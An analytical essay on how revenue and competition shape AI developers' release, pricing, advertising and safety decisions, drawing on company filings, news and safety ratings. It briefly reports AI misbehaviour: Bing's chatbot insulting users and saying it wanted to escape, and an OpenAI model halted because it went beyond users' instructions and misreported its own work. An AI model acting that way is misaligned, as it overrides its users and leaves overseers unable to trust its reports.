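OpenAI and Anthropic entered these markets as challengers, but each now has a large business to lose. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in $10 billion (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Anthropic's share prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

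| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Main sources | Consumer subscriptions, business products, fees for model use, adverts | Fees for model use (about 80%), subscriptions (about 20%) |
| Adverts | $2 billion a year before the holiday season | None |

The third-quarter figure for Anthropic comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The 80/20 split covers the first half of the year and comes from the notes to the prospectus, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's four sources of income but does not give the amount each one earns.

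OpenAI is under pressure to earn more soon. In December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's main measure of success, and that they should plan for the next six months instead of the next two years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, adds that at the end of November revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below target.

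In Zhang and colleagues' data, a developer appeared to gain little by delaying a better model, because rivals will soon take the old model's customers anyway. If developers are protecting revenue, they are therefore more likely to do it through their choices about what to give away, whom to supply and which models to keep to themselves.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A developer that publishes them lets anyone with suitable computers run and modify the model without paying the developer, and it cannot withdraw them. As with any other release, the cost to the developer is the revenue it loses beyond what rivals' free models would have taken anyway.

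OpenAI probably lost little revenue by publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's announcement, the larger version performed nearly as well as o4-mini, which the company was then selling. This undercut its own product, but the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were already giving away strong models. In January, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

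OpenAI said it published the model to widen access and to give the world an open model made in America. It had postponed the release for safety tests, in which its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open models could do. This safety argument, like the commercial one, leaves out whatever rivals' models would cause anyway. So safety and revenue both explain why OpenAI published a middling model and kept its best. Competition explains the timing better than wider access does, because wider access would have been just as good a reason to publish in 2023.

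Cheap rivals can also force a developer to cut prices on its existing models. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, then its leading reasoning model, by 80%, and said it had found a more efficient way to run the model. The efficiency gain let OpenAI afford the cut, but a company without competitors would have kept more of the saving.

Meta has become less open with its models. In a 2024 letter defending open models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing them did not undercut Meta's revenue. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

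Meta can't have made this change to protect existing revenue, because it still earned almost nothing from selling models. A better commercial explanation is that Meta had begun spending far more on AI and did not want to hand the results to competitors. It had thought about competitors even in its open period, when its licence for Llama 2, an earlier open model, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Safety does not explain that clause, since a model is no more dangerous when a very large company uses it than when an anonymous user does. But the clause doesn't show that Zuckerberg's later concern about safety was insincere.

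The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Later in November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, also Chinese, had launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. Alibaba presented the model as a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It can sell access to a closed model through its large cloud business. Moonshot is much smaller, and free distribution helps it reach developers who might otherwise never try its models.

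Alibaba has followed this pattern for several generations, publishing many smaller Qwen models while keeping the "Max" models closed. It did so even when the Max models were clearly weaker than the best American ones, so it probably wasn't withholding them because they were dangerous. Revenue explains Alibaba's choice better than those of the other three companies. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data before publishing, which suggests that developers worried about misuse have imperfect alternatives to keeping their models closed.

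### Adverts or subscriptions

Altman once described advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026 he confirmed that adverts were coming to ChatGPT, citing the cost of computing and the need to serve people who would rather not pay, according to Storyboard18, an Indian marketing news site. OpenAI shows adverts to users of its free plan and of ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* reports that Plus at $20, Pro at $200 and the business plans do not show adverts. Users of the free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

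These rules protect subscription revenue. Before the holiday season, ChatGPT's adverts earned revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion, which rose to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the lower figure is about $1.67 per user a year, whereas a Plus subscriber pays $240. The average is higher among people who see adverts, since paying users and some countries are exempt, but OpenAI would still need to show adverts to a great many people to make up for one lost subscriber.

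A cheap plan with adverts can reduce a developer's revenue from existing subscribers. In four experiments with 1,063 participants, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, found that adding one advert-supported plan led free users to upgrade but also led paying subscribers to downgrade. Offering two such plans reduced the downgrading. One explanation they propose is that more plans are harder to compare, so subscribers keep the one they have. The experiments measured preferences and intentions, not what ChatGPT's customers did. OpenAI loses $12 a month when a ChatGPT Plus subscriber moves to Go and gains $8 when a free user does, so it needs three upgrades to offset every two downgrades, before counting advertising revenue and computing costs.

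Competition has pushed OpenAI to cut prices further in India. Perplexity arranged for a phone company to give customers there a year of Perplexity's paid plan. OpenAI then introduced ChatGPT Go in the country in August 2025 at about $5 a month, and in November it made Go free for a year to Indians who signed up.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* models the choice between adverts and subscriptions one answer at a time. Whenever somebody who doesn't subscribe asks a question, the company either attaches an advert to the answer or leaves it out. An advert earns money immediately if the person reads the answer. An answer without one earns nothing at first, but it makes the person more likely to keep using the product and eventually to subscribe. The company should show the advert when:

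**chance the person reads the answer × advert revenue ≥ future value after an advert-free answer − future value after an answer with an advert**

The future values are expected profits, discounted to the present. Computing costs are left out of the immediate comparison because both answers cost the same to produce. Suppose an advert earns 5 cents if the person reads the answer, and there is an 80% chance they will, so the advert is worth 4 cents. If leaving it out would add only 1 cent to the future value of a casual user, the company should show it. But suppose another person is close to subscribing, and a subscription is worth $100 to the company. If one more advert-free answer raises the chance of a subscription by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 10 cents, so the company should leave the advert out.

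In the model, adverts are therefore the better choice on questions that advertisers pay well for, such as which washing machine to buy, and for people who don't mind them. Advert-free answers are better for people whom adverts would drive away and on questions where a good answer shows what the product can do. When a person is about to subscribe, higher computing costs for free users strengthen the case for an advert-free answer, because it moves that person off the free plan sooner.

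In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing adverts earned more at first but left fewer active users and subscribers. Never showing them cost the most early on but produced the most subscribers. The best policy mixed the two, and a company that began with many adverts could not fully recover by removing them later. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that subscribers never leave, though real subscribers can cancel when a rival improves.

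According to the model, stronger competition should lead to fewer adverts, because users annoyed by them can switch to a rival. This result depends partly on assuming that the long-term advantage of advert-free answers does not shrink as rivals improve. OpenAI's behaviour has matched this prediction only some of the time. In December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining users, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT (PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*). But OpenAI expanded its adverts throughout 2026, while Anthropic was overtaking it in revenue.

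In the model, a company that cares less about the future shows more adverts, which may explain the difference. OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, and Brockman's instruction to plan around six months is close to the preference for earlier revenue in the model. OpenAI also reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of users' trust. That would make adverts less harmful than it had feared, but a few weeks of tests cannot show their long-term effect.

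OpenAI's stated reason for adverts is largely financial, so a hidden revenue motive would explain little more. Anthropic, which refuses adverts, said in February 2026 that they would give it incentives that conflict with helping users, and that it earned its money from business contracts and subscriptions.

Both parts of that statement are plausible, but refusing adverts costs Anthropic very little. Even with 100 million users, adverts would bring in only about $170 million a year at OpenAI's average of $1.67 per user, or roughly 0.25% of Anthropic's current revenue. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic treats the computing that free users consume as a marketing expense, because people who try Claude may persuade their employers to buy it. An assistant without adverts is also easier to sell to a company that will give it confidential documents. Anthropic's refusal would be better evidence of principle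 if the company depended on free users as heavily as OpenAI does.

### Competing with customers

A developer that sells access to its models can also launch products that compete with those its customers build on them. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and pays the developer $12 of that for the model. If the developer wins a user with its own assistant, it collects the whole $20, a gain of $8. But the company may respond by switching its remaining users to another developer's model, which costs the first developer $12 for each of them. If the company had 100 users and did this, the developer would have to win more than 60 of them to increase its revenue.

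Anthropic took this risk with Claude Code, its programming agent, which competes with coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot that also use its models. Such agents can bring in a lot of money. According to the prospectus, Enterprise plan users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. This comparison exaggerates how much Claude Code adds to a typical user's spending, because it compares the heaviest users of one product with average users of another.

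Anthropic depends on its competitors in other ways. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all offer their own AI products. The three companies presumably keep selling Claude because a customer who wanted it would otherwise buy it from another cloud company.

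Smaller customers have less protection. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a coding company, after reports that OpenAI was buying it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that computing capacity was scarce and the company wanted to keep it for lasting partners, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic can hardly have solved its computing shortage in those few weeks. Competition with OpenAI explains why it chose to limit Windsurf in particular, though the shortage may have forced it to limit some customer.

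In August 2025 Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, Wired reported. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing AI services, and that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception is consistent with the stated reason, but the rule itself serves a commercial purpose. In both cases Anthropic gave up sales to avoid strengthening a rival, much as Salesforce did when it restricted outside tools' access to Slack data, so neither case is strictly cannibalisation.

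### Keeping the strongest models back

Developers sometimes limit their best models for reasons other than revenue, and the clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it to about 50 organisations instead of the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The recipients maintained widely used software or defended networks, and Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in free use. Safety explains this choice better than revenue does, because a company restricting a model for revenue would have sold it to the highest bidders, and one afraid of helping competitors would not have included Google and Microsoft among the first recipients. Mythos Preview may also have been expensive to run, since its price after the free use ran out was five times that of Anthropic's best public model.

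When computing is scarce, releasing a new model can reduce existing revenue even if it takes no customers from the old one. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on computing costs of $5.6 billion, or about $2.08 for each dollar of computing. Suppose a new model would earn only $1.50 per dollar. If Anthropic had spare computers, it would gain 50 cents for every dollar it spent running the model. If every computer were already busy, it would have to move some from products earning $2.08, and would lose 58 cents for every dollar of computing it moved. A limited release at a high price avoids that loss. 华尔街见闻 argues that Anthropic's shortage already leads it to favour companies running agents over individual subscribers.

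A company's claim that it lacks computing power can be true and still reflect concerns about revenue. With GPT-4.5, the shortage was clearly real. When OpenAI released the model in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of graphics processors, so subscribers paying $200 a month would get it first. OpenAI charged outside developers 30 times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to its standard model, yet it withdrew GPT-4.5 from them that July in favour of a cheaper model of similar quality. If OpenAI had invented the shortage only to justify the price, it would have kept charging that price.

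Developers have sometimes admitted that they fear copying. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation, and the better model's written reasoning is especially useful for this. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the full reasoning from users. It gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons, along with users' experience and its own ability to monitor the model. This admission is stronger evidence than most company statements, because companies seldom volunteer an unflattering motive. The concern is more about future revenue than existing sales, since a copied model would compete with whatever OpenAI sold next.

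A developer may also earn more by using its best model than by selling it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If a model speeds up research, keeping it private for a few months gives the developer a lead and prevents competitors from copying its outputs. The delay also leaves time for safety tests, so outsiders can't infer the motive from its length. There would be stronger evidence of a commercial motive if a developer used a model widely for its own research while describing it as too dangerous for carefully chosen customers.

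Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors may therefore turn down profitable sales, but the duty does not specify which ones. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, which may be natural in a document written to attract investors.

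Computing contracts will make it more expensive to hold models back. Tully puts Anthropic's listed contracts at $630 billion, of which the company must pay 70% whether or not it uses the capacity. Leaving capacity idle saves nothing once the company has to pay for it, so a model that earned too little to be worth running during a shortage becomes worth selling. If Anthropic still withholds a model when it has spare capacity, it will have a reason other than a shortage of computing.

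## Whether challengers release riskier AI systems than incumbents

If having little to lose makes a company less careful, then of two companies with equally capable AI systems, the one with less revenue at risk should release its system earlier, test it less, publish less about its safety or have more serious incidents. The evidence for this is mixed. Microsoft moved much faster with AI in search, where it had little to lose, than in office software. But Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than Google and Meta in independent safety ratings, and some challengers have held back systems they could have sold.

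### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online. According to AIPressRoom, Meta had trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers and said it could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Galactica also produced "alarmingly plausible nonsense", according to *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022). Meta took down the public demonstration after three days of criticism.

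OpenAI kept ChatGPT running even though it made things up, as Meta's science model had. This fits the idea that a company with an established business is less willing to tolerate a public failure, since Meta had a famous name and a huge advertising business while OpenAI had little of either. Cannibalisation doesn't explain the difference, though, because Meta sold nothing that a science model would have replaced. Meta also released its model before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

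Taking down the demonstration probably protected Meta's reputation more than it protected the public. Snoswell and Burgess point out that anyone could still get the model's code, and *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the Galactica team kept offering the models to researchers. A company worried mainly about harm would have withdrawn the code and models too. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, seemed to blame the critics, complaining in a post that Hasnain (2022) reproduces from MIT Technology Review that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

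The two products also differed in ways unrelated to their makers' finances. LeCun had promoted Galactica as a tool for writing papers with relevant references, a use in which invented sources are especially harmful. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a general chatbot and warned users that it could be wrong. ChatGPT also became popular within days, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep it online. Meta faced criticism of Galactica without similar popularity to offset it.

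### Microsoft in search and in office software

Microsoft is a closer comparison because it was a challenger in search and an incumbent in office software, with the same leaders and the same supplier of AI models in both. It presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within about a week, people in more than 169 countries were testing it, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. By 22 February, Microsoft was bringing it to phones (Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023)).

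Microsoft took much longer to release its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It began testing Copilot with 20 companies in March and announced an invitation-only paid preview for 600 customers in May (Microsoft, 2023). Copilot went on general sale to large companies in November. Even then, customers had to buy at least 300 licences and could not get a free trial, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023).

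| | Bing chatbot | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's position in the market | About 3% of searches worldwide | Dominant |
| Public announcement | February 2023 | March 2023 |
| Early users | People in more than 169 countries | 20 companies, then an invited group of 600 |
| Next step | Phones, about two weeks after the announcement | General sale to large companies, more than seven months after the announcement |
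| Price | Free | $30 per user per month |

Microsoft's executives said that having a small share of search made them bolder. In an interview carried by The Irish Times, *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023), Nadella predicted that the gross margin on search (the share of revenue left after direct costs) would fall permanently. Microsoft's search business had brought in $11 billion the year before, and he was willing to accept lower earnings from it for a chance to take some of Google's. He said the margin was a bonus for Microsoft, but Google's managers "have to defend it all". Google had 93% of searches and Bing 3%, so if AI answers reduced the profit on every search by one cent, Google would lose about 31 times as much as Microsoft.

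Microsoft also stood to gain a lot relative to its existing search revenue. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for the search business, told investors on Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) that one more percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. That is about 18% of what Microsoft was earning from search. Ockenden acknowledged that AI answers would cost more to provide. Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, added that its small share allowed Microsoft to keep experimenting and releasing features quickly.

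Microsoft released its Bing chatbot despite warnings. In 2022, its ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to a New York Times article excerpted by apicciano in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* OpenAI, which supplied the chatbot's model, GPT-4, reportedly advised Microsoft to move slowly (techyes, citing the Wall Street Journal). Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, according to Madhyamam, citing the New Yorker.

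Within days of the launch, Microsoft's chatbot was insulting some users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 a day. It said in a post that internal testing would not typically have found such long conversations. But users in India appear to have met the same behaviour months earlier, according to Fortune (2023), so Microsoft also had evidence from outside its internal testing.

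The contrast between Bing and Copilot is the best evidence that a company takes more risk where it has less to lose. It is weak evidence about cannibalisation, however, because Copilot put few seat licences at risk. Microsoft had more reason to fear that Copilot's errors would damage its existing office business, for instance by revealing one employee's confidential files to another. Part of Copilot's delay was also due to the kind of product it was, since even a start-up selling an assistant that read a company's email would have had to satisfy that company's security staff, unlike the provider of a free search engine.

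Microsoft may also have hurried because it believed it was in a race. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about problems they could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product usually wins. The same argument applies to incumbents. Google launched Bard that month over the objections of two of its reviewers.

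Releasing Bing chat did not win Microsoft much of Google's business. Later in 2023 Nadella called his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*. But Microsoft lost little by trying, and companies that stand to lose little can take more risks.

### Independent safety ratings

Pairs of cases are easy to cherry-pick, so ratings that apply the same questions to every developer are a useful check. The best known come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each company's score is the average of its grades, with an A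 worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

| Company | Large business besides AI models | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | None | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Search advertising | C | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | Social media advertising | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | None | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
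| Alibaba Cloud | Online retail and cloud computing | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Part of the same group as X | D | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | None | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | None | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

Google, Meta and Alibaba can be counted as incumbents, since each belongs to a group with a large older business that AI could affect. They average 1.40, and the other six companies average 1.21. The hypothesis predicts a gap in this direction, but three companies drawn at random from the nine would have an average rank at least as high more than a third of the time. The result also depends on the classification of xAI, which belongs to the same group as the social network X. Counting xAI as an incumbent reverses the gap, with incumbents averaging 1.21 and challengers 1.32.

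The hypothesis looks much better if incumbents are defined as companies with a lot to lose, even if they have no older business. Anthropic and OpenAI then count as incumbents, because they now earn billions from their models and a serious failure could cost them a great deal. Together with Google, Meta and Alibaba, they average 1.83, while the remaining four companies average 0.58. But companies with large revenues can also afford more safety researchers, and an unsafe company with plenty of money might still produce thorough reports. Anthropic also earned its reputation for safety before it earned much revenue.

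The ratings have changed faster than the companies' businesses. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Months earlier, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) had listed Meta, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies with some of the worst grades for existential safety. Meta had no sudden increase in advertising revenue to protect in those months, but it did publish a more detailed safety framework, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the company's improvements.

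The grades depend on openness as well as safe conduct. The indicators cover whistleblowing, lobbying and whether a company took part in the institute's survey, and the five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. The panel's grades for risk assessment more closely reflect how much a company tests before release. The three strongest developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all received a C+ for risk assessment, so Google, the incumbent, did no better than the two challengers.

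### Safety reports published with new models

The timing of safety reports is easier to check than the quality of a company's testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish information about what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. Google and xAI were among them, but each released a leading model in 2025 without a safety report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a key safety report, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published on 9 April. A week later, Google published a six-page model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. It published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers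 accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google defended itself partly by calling the product a preview. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it promised a detailed report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. If general availability counts as the release date, the full report was roughly on time, though anyone could already use the preview. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Google has since been more punctual. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out.

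xAI's record is worse. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025 it published no safety report at all, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. An earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X only days before. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". He thought Google and OpenAI had problems of their own but at least documented what they tested, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Marks works for a competitor and Hendrycks for xAI, so neither was a neutral judge.

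xAI published its first model card and a risk framework that August. The framework set a very low bar, allowing the company to deploy a model if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. By April 2026 xAI was publishing more, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. The Future of Life Institute still gave the company an F, because its tests did not cover AI research and nothing obliged xAI to hold back a model that crossed a danger threshold.

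Among the other companies, both incumbents and challengers have released models with little or no safety documentation. Meta published only a brief card for Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI already had stronger ones. According to Transformer, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card at a time when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all published cards with their newest models. On this record, xAI differs from the other American developers, but challengers as a group don't differ from incumbents.

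### Cautious challengers and a fast incumbent

Anthropic is the clearest exception. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had almost no revenue for a chatbot to cannibalise and little business for a failure to damage, yet it held Claude back, much as Google held back LaMDA. Its limited release of Mythos Preview in 2026 is a weaker exception, because by then it had a large business to protect and the danger was unusual. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks, in some cases for under $50 each.

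OpenAI has also given up a release that could have earned it money. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the company halted the model's launch in September 2026 after tests showed that it could go beyond users' instructions and misreport its own work. OpenAI was under strong pressure to earn more, which would have favored a launch. But an agent that misreports its work is also a poor product, and business customers might have left. The delay was short, as OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

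Moonshot accepted a weaker model when it removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills", that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. A challenger indifferent to risk would have kept all of it and advertised the higher score. The risk is still considerable because other people can use the published weights to train the missing skills back in.

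Meta, by contrast, quickly released an AI product that can do real damage. Personal agents act through a user's own accounts, so they can send the wrong email or spend the user's money by mistake. On 21 October 2026, Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy". OpenAI also launched its agents, called Dots, in September, but only for its more expensive plans. It opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse" (2026).

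Meta had far more existing revenue than OpenAI, yet it reached a mass audience sooner. It also had some reason to fear that an agent would reduce its advertising revenue, since people whose agents check social media for them see fewer adverts. Meta may have reasoned that a rival's agent would take those users anyway. OpenAI's slower start could have been a safety measure, but it also saved computing power and gave people a reason to buy a more expensive plan.

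### Other differences between the companies

A few leaders can account for much of the apparent difference between types of company. Elon Musk runs xAI, and former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Both companies began as challengers, but they are at nearly opposite ends of the ratings. Musk had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, so a leader's stated beliefs don't reliably predict a company's rating either.

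The ratings differ more by country than between incumbents and challengers. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap more than five times the one between the companies with an older business and the rest. The gap between countries doesn't mean Chinese models are that much more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflect Chinese regulation, because neither company has published a safety framework of its own. Strict law doesn't guarantee a good rating, though, since Mistral is based in the European Union and came last.

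Governments can also change a company's release record directly. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. Someone looking only at the dates might conclude that Anthropic had rushed out an unsafe model and then chosen to withdraw it out of fear.

More capable models need more restrictions, which makes it hard to compare companies by how often they restrict their models. A developer whose model cannot find software flaws, for example, has no reason to limit access to network defenders. So leading developers look more cautious partly because their models are more capable. Their mistakes may also have more serious consequences. A test of whether challengers release riskier systems therefore has to compare equally capable models, and few of the available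 comparisons do this.

The number of incidents depends on the number of users. Suppose one chatbot has a billion users and ten serious incidents a year, and another has 20 million users and one incident. The smaller chatbot has five times as many incidents per user, although the larger one appears in the news far more often. Families have sued both OpenAI and Google over deaths in which they say a chatbot encouraged self-harm, but lawsuits are not enough to show which product is safer without figures for how people use each one.

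Reporters also watch some companies and countries more closely than others. Semafor reported that testers had complained about Bing's chatbot before its launch, but its behaviour became a scandal only after a New York Times columnist published his conversation with it. A lesser-known company could have had the same failure without anyone outside noticing. Close attention can make a famous company more careful, but it also exposes more of the company's incidents. Incident counts could therefore make incumbents look worse than challengers even if the incumbents are safer.

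### How strong the association is

Across companies, having little revenue to lose is only weakly associated with releasing riskier AI systems. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fit this pattern, but Anthropic is a large exception, and Google's and Meta's records are too uneven to support a clear contrast. With only nine rated companies, reclassifying one can reverse the result.

The association looks stronger within Microsoft, where leadership, nationality and the source of the model were the same. But that comparison suggests a fear of damaging an existing business more than a fear of cannibalisation, and it covers one company in one year. Researchers could test the association better by repeating the comparison across many companies that sell similar AI systems both in markets they dominate and in markets they are entering. They would need to record the date of each release, the testing before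 it and the number of users after it.

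## How competition changes developers' safety commitments

A challenger can make other companies less careful even if its own product is no riskier than theirs. In the earlier example of an AI product that takes sales from an older one, the incumbent at first accepts a failure chance of at most 0.3%. After a rival's release, that limit rises to 1.4%, because holding back no longer protects the older product's sales. This can happen even if the incumbent's managers care about safety as much as before.

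### From a rival's release to a shorter review

Safety standards could fall across an industry if a challenger's release makes waiting more expensive for the incumbent, the incumbent shortens its safety review in response, and the shorter review becomes normal.

There is good evidence that AI developers feel pressure from competitors. ChatGPT's release led Google to declare a "code red". In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, and described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The statement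 shows that they feel this pressure, but not how much revenue a delay would cost.

The evidence that companies shorten their reviews comes mostly from one company, Google, which reportedly created a fast-track review in 2023 and overruled a risk assessment to launch Bard. Some of the sources are anonymous.

The idea that shorter reviews become normal has the least support. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in 2025, but it published the Gemini 3 Pro model card on the day of release. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Safety policies have also spread since Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have them. But a published policy can still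 allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful.

### What the frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have strong safeguards before it releases a model that could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. But if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards against that kind of danger. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

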